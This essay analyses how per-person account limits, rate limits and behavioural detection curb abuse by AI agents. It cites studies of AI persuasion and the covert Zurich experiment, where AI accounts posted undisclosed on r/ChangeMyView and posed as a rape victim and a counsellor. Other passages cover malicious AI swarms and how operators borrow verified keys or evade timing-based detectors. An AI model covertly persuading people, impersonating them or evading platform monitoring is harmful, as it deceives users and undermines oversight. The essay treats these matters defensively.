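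The site has even less evidence in the case of the stranger's agent. When Wiz found Moltbook's database open, it contained the secret keys of all 1.5 million agents, and anyone who copied one could have posted as that agent. Someone who rents Anna's key can likewise post as her agent. A sudden change in location or writing style might raise suspicion, but it could also mean that Anna has gone on holiday or switched to a new model. Suzuki's method would detect a different network acting under the same key, but not the same network taking instructions from someone else.

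The stranger could also use Anna's registration without having her key. Anna's registered agent could accept requests from other people's agents, pass them to Exa and return the results, perhaps for a small fee. Exa would see a correctly registered wallet. A site could ask Anna to confirm important actions on her phone. That would stop a thief who had copied only the key, but Anna could approve a paying customer's requests as easily as her own.

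Exa counts all these searches toward one humanId's limit of 100 free searches, whether they come from Anna, her agents or a stranger's agents, so the limit works without establishing who made them.

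## Which abuses a limit on accounts reduces

A limit per person works on votes, reviews and ticket sales in much the same way as on Exa's free searches. It does less against fraud, which may take only one convincing account, or against an agent that argues with thousands of people from a single login. The table sorts common abuses by how much a strict limit per person would reduce them.

| Abuse | Effect of the limit | Reason |
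|---|---|---|
| Fake votes and likes | Large | Each account adds one to the count |
| Fake reviews | Large | Each account enters the average once |
| Repeated free trials | Large | Each account gets one trial |
| Bulk ticket buying | Large | The seller sets a maximum per account |
| Faked public agreement | Large | Readers notice how many different people seem to agree |
| Harassment by a fake crowd | Large | The target has to block each account separately |
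| Harassment by one person | Small | One account is enough to send a threat |
| Fraud | Small until a ban | One account can deceive many people in turn |
| Persuasion in conversation | Small | One account can hold many conversations |
| Flooding a discussion | Small without a rate limit | One account can post without pause |

Even where a limit has a large effect, that effect depends on how many accounts the operator needs. Suppose Ben's restaurant has 40 reviews that average 3.5 stars, and he wants an average of 4. He needs 20 more five-star reviews, because (40 × 3.5 + 20 × 5) / 60 = 4. If a CAPTCHA is the only barrier, 20 accounts cost him about ten cents. With one account per person, his own review raises the average only to 3.54, and he has to find 19 other people. At the illustrative price of $25 each, this would cost him $475, which he might well pay.

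Small forums are vulnerable for the same reason. Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts* describes an older experiment in which researchers easily pushed posts to the front page of r/netsec, a Reddit forum about computer security. They solved the CAPTCHAs by hand.

### How much one account can do

A limit on accounts does not limit what each account does. On Moltbook, which had no rate limit, four accounts wrote 131,399 (32%) of the roughly 406,000 comments that *The Moltbook Illusion* examined. The busiest wrote 46,074. Nearly all of the four accounts' comments date from a single day, 5 February 2026, so the busiest averaged about 32 a minute.

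One operator probably ran all four accounts, because when two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Their comments varied more in content than usual, however, so there may have been several operators. Under a limit of one account per person, a single operator would have needed only three other people to register the rest. A limit of one comment a minute would have cut the busiest account's comments that day from 46,074 to 1,440.

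Porcelli gives the general bound for reading. If a person can open N sessions on a site in an epoch, each session lasts for a time T, and the site allows R pages per unit of time, the person and their programs can fetch at most N × R × T pages. Five one-hour sessions at ten pages a minute come to 3,000 pages. For accounts that stay open, N becomes the per-person limit k, and T becomes the whole period:

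actions per person ≤ k × R × T

Suppose a forum sets k = 1 but has no rate limit, and Anna's agent posts once a minute. In 30 days it writes 43,200 comments. In the news comment sections studied in *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), the least active 40% of commenters typically posted once or twice. If an ordinary forum member posts twice a month, Anna's agent writes as many comments as 21,600 members. A limit of 20 comments a day would reduce its output to 600 a month, as many as 300 members write.

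With k = 3 and unlinkable pseudonyms, the agent could post 1,800 comments a month. To keep the total at 600, the forum would have to cut each account's limit to six or seven comments a day. That would inconvenience an honest person who uses only one account.

### Persuasion needs attention more than accounts

AI systems are now very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

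In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

None of this requires more than one account. The fundraising firm's canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. An agent that held 100 conversations at once, each lasting the study's median of 14 minutes, would complete 10,000 in about 23 hours. To prevent this, a platform would have to limit how many people one account can contact.

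Limits on length and speed could also help. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Such a limit would therefore remove the AI's advantage over experts, but it would still be as persuasive as the best humans in the study.

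Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to take part, and few people online will spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more covert approach. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because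 a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open debate.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. This lack of evidence may be partly because covert campaigns are hard to observe.

If persuaders lack attention, fake accounts can help them get it. An operator can use 200 accounts to vote a post onto a forum's front page, where many more people will read it. A limit on accounts would make that harder, although it would not make the post less persuasive.

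### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used the accounts to post replies without disclosing that AI had written them.

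*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the team used 34 accounts. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments in total, while the archive moderators later released contains 1,532 from 33 accounts.

The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a delay of around 15 minutes. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

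- Generic replies used only the text of the post and won deltas 17% of the time.
- Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. They won deltas 18% of the time.
- Replies from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas succeeded 9% of the time.

Human replies won deltas about 3% of the time. The comparison with humans was not randomised, and the team kept only 478 of its 1,061 posts because the rest had since been deleted. A delta also shows only that a person who had asked for counterarguments found one convincing at the time. Still, a gap of three to six times is large, and the team reported that no user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments.

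The experiment drew strong condemnation when the moderators revealed it in April 2025. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI content, and that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the accounts claimed some personal identity in 43% of the archived comments.

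404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer calling the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university formally warned the lead researcher but initially defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The university later said the team would not publish, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

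A limit of one account per person would not have stopped the experiment. The 34 accounts together averaged about 15 comments a day, which one account could easily have posted. Having many accounts mainly let the team use incompatible life stories. If one account had posted as both a trauma counsellor and a patient of a bad foreign hospital, its public history would have looked suspicious.

### Swarms and the appearance of agreement

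The number of accounts matters much more when an operator wants to imitate a crowd. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied styles, adapt to reactions and need little human oversight. They warn that one operator could run thousands of these agents.

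They expect such swarms to create a false impression of agreement. People base their opinions partly on what others around them seem to think, so a hundred accounts that seem independent can influence someone whom a single account would not. Swarms could also harass a journalist or politician from thousands of accounts until the target withdraws from public life.

These harms are mostly a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call them conditional. They cite research on a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

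Public counts of AI-run accounts in real campaigns are rare, especially for review fraud. Meta's figures on the covert networks it removed do not show how many of those accounts were run by AI. The four prolific Moltbook accounts are better documented, but Moltbook is a site meant for agents.

### When only some accounts are verified

A platform that introduces enrolment will probably keep its unverified accounts, at least at first. The limit then applies only to people who choose to enrol, and an operator can keep using unverified accounts unless verification changes what an account can do.

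A label alone may not change much for readers. In a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, reported by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, labelling a policy message as written by AI or by a human expert made no difference to how persuasive it was, although most participants believed the label. A "verified person" label describes the account, not the author of the text, but the result is still not encouraging. Teaching people about AI persuasion may work better, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

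Verification can have a stronger effect on ranking if the forum counts only verified votes. Giving unverified votes a small weight is risky. If each counts for one hundredth of a verified vote, 100 unverified accounts equal one verified account. At half a cent per CAPTCHA, those 100 cost 50 cents, so no operator would pay $25 for an enrolment just to vote. Enrolment would be cheaper only if the weight were below 1/5,000, which is almost the same as ignoring unverified votes.

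Ignoring unverified accounts gives the few verified ones more power. Suppose a forum has a million accounts and 5% are verified. An operator who controls 500 verified accounts has 0.05% of all accounts but 1% of those whose votes count. Schroeder and colleagues also worry that readers and ranking systems overwhelmed by AI posts will rely on signals such as verification badges and follower counts, which would favour celebrities and large brands over ordinary users.

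These advantages make verified accounts worth stealing. A thief who takes over Anna's account gets her badge and her posting history, and the registry can't detect the theft because it involves no new enrollment. Schroeder and colleagues suggest periodic re-verification. If the forum asked for fresh proof every 30 days, a thief who had her login but not her wallet would keep the account for 15 days on average, assuming thefts happen at random times. With a fixed platform pseudonym, Anna could also prove the account was hers and have the forum remove the thief. Neither measure helps if the thief has her wallet too, or if she rented out the account herself.

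### Working with behavioural detection

Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be coincidental. They describe this as an arms race in which defenders can make attacks more expensive and easier to detect but cannot prevent them all.

The Zurich experiment suggests that automated filters can detect accounts that readers miss. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. The other 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. It is unclear how long the filters took or which signals they used.

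On Moltbook, the 12-second gap disappeared after the four accounts stopped posting. Another busy account then posted with a median gap of 2.2 seconds, and a third kind of script had gaps of about 3 seconds. A detector tuned to 12 seconds would have missed both.

A limit on accounts would make detection more useful. If Reddit had allowed one account per person under a fixed pseudonym, the Zurich team would have needed a new person to replace each banned account. The limit would also force operators to use each account more heavily, which is easier to notice. An operator who wants 10,000 posts a day can write one from each of 10,000 accounts, but an operator with only 200 accounts has to write 50 from each.

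Detection in turn catches some of the abuse that the limit misses. The registry cannot detect the marketing firm's 200 paid enrolments, but the forum may notice that those accounts always praise the same restaurants within minutes of each other. The forum may also mistake a real group of friends or campaigners for a firm, because such groups post in bursts too. With k = 1, a mistaken ban is more serious because the person cannot open another account, so a forum that adopts the limit needs a good appeals process.

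### The burden on honest users

Every honest user has to enrol, while an operator can treat enrolment as a business expense. If a million members each take five minutes to enrol, they spend about 83,000 hours. A firm that enrols 200 people at the same speed uses about 17 hours of their time and spends $5,000, at $25 per person. If 2% of the million members have no accepted document, 20,000 people lose access, but the firm can recruit people who have one.

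Honest people also have reasons to want a second account. Anna may want to discuss her work under one name and her medical condition under another. With k = 1 she has to choose. Raising k to 2 would let her do both, but it would also let the firm have 400 accounts instead of 200. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online lack identification and that dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, which platform pseudonyms could allow.

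These drawbacks are easier to justify for some actions than for others. A forum could let anyone read and make a modest number of posts, and require enrolment only for voting and writing reviews, where each extra account adds directly to the harm. Anna could then discuss her illness from an unverified account, while Ben could still review his own restaurant only once.
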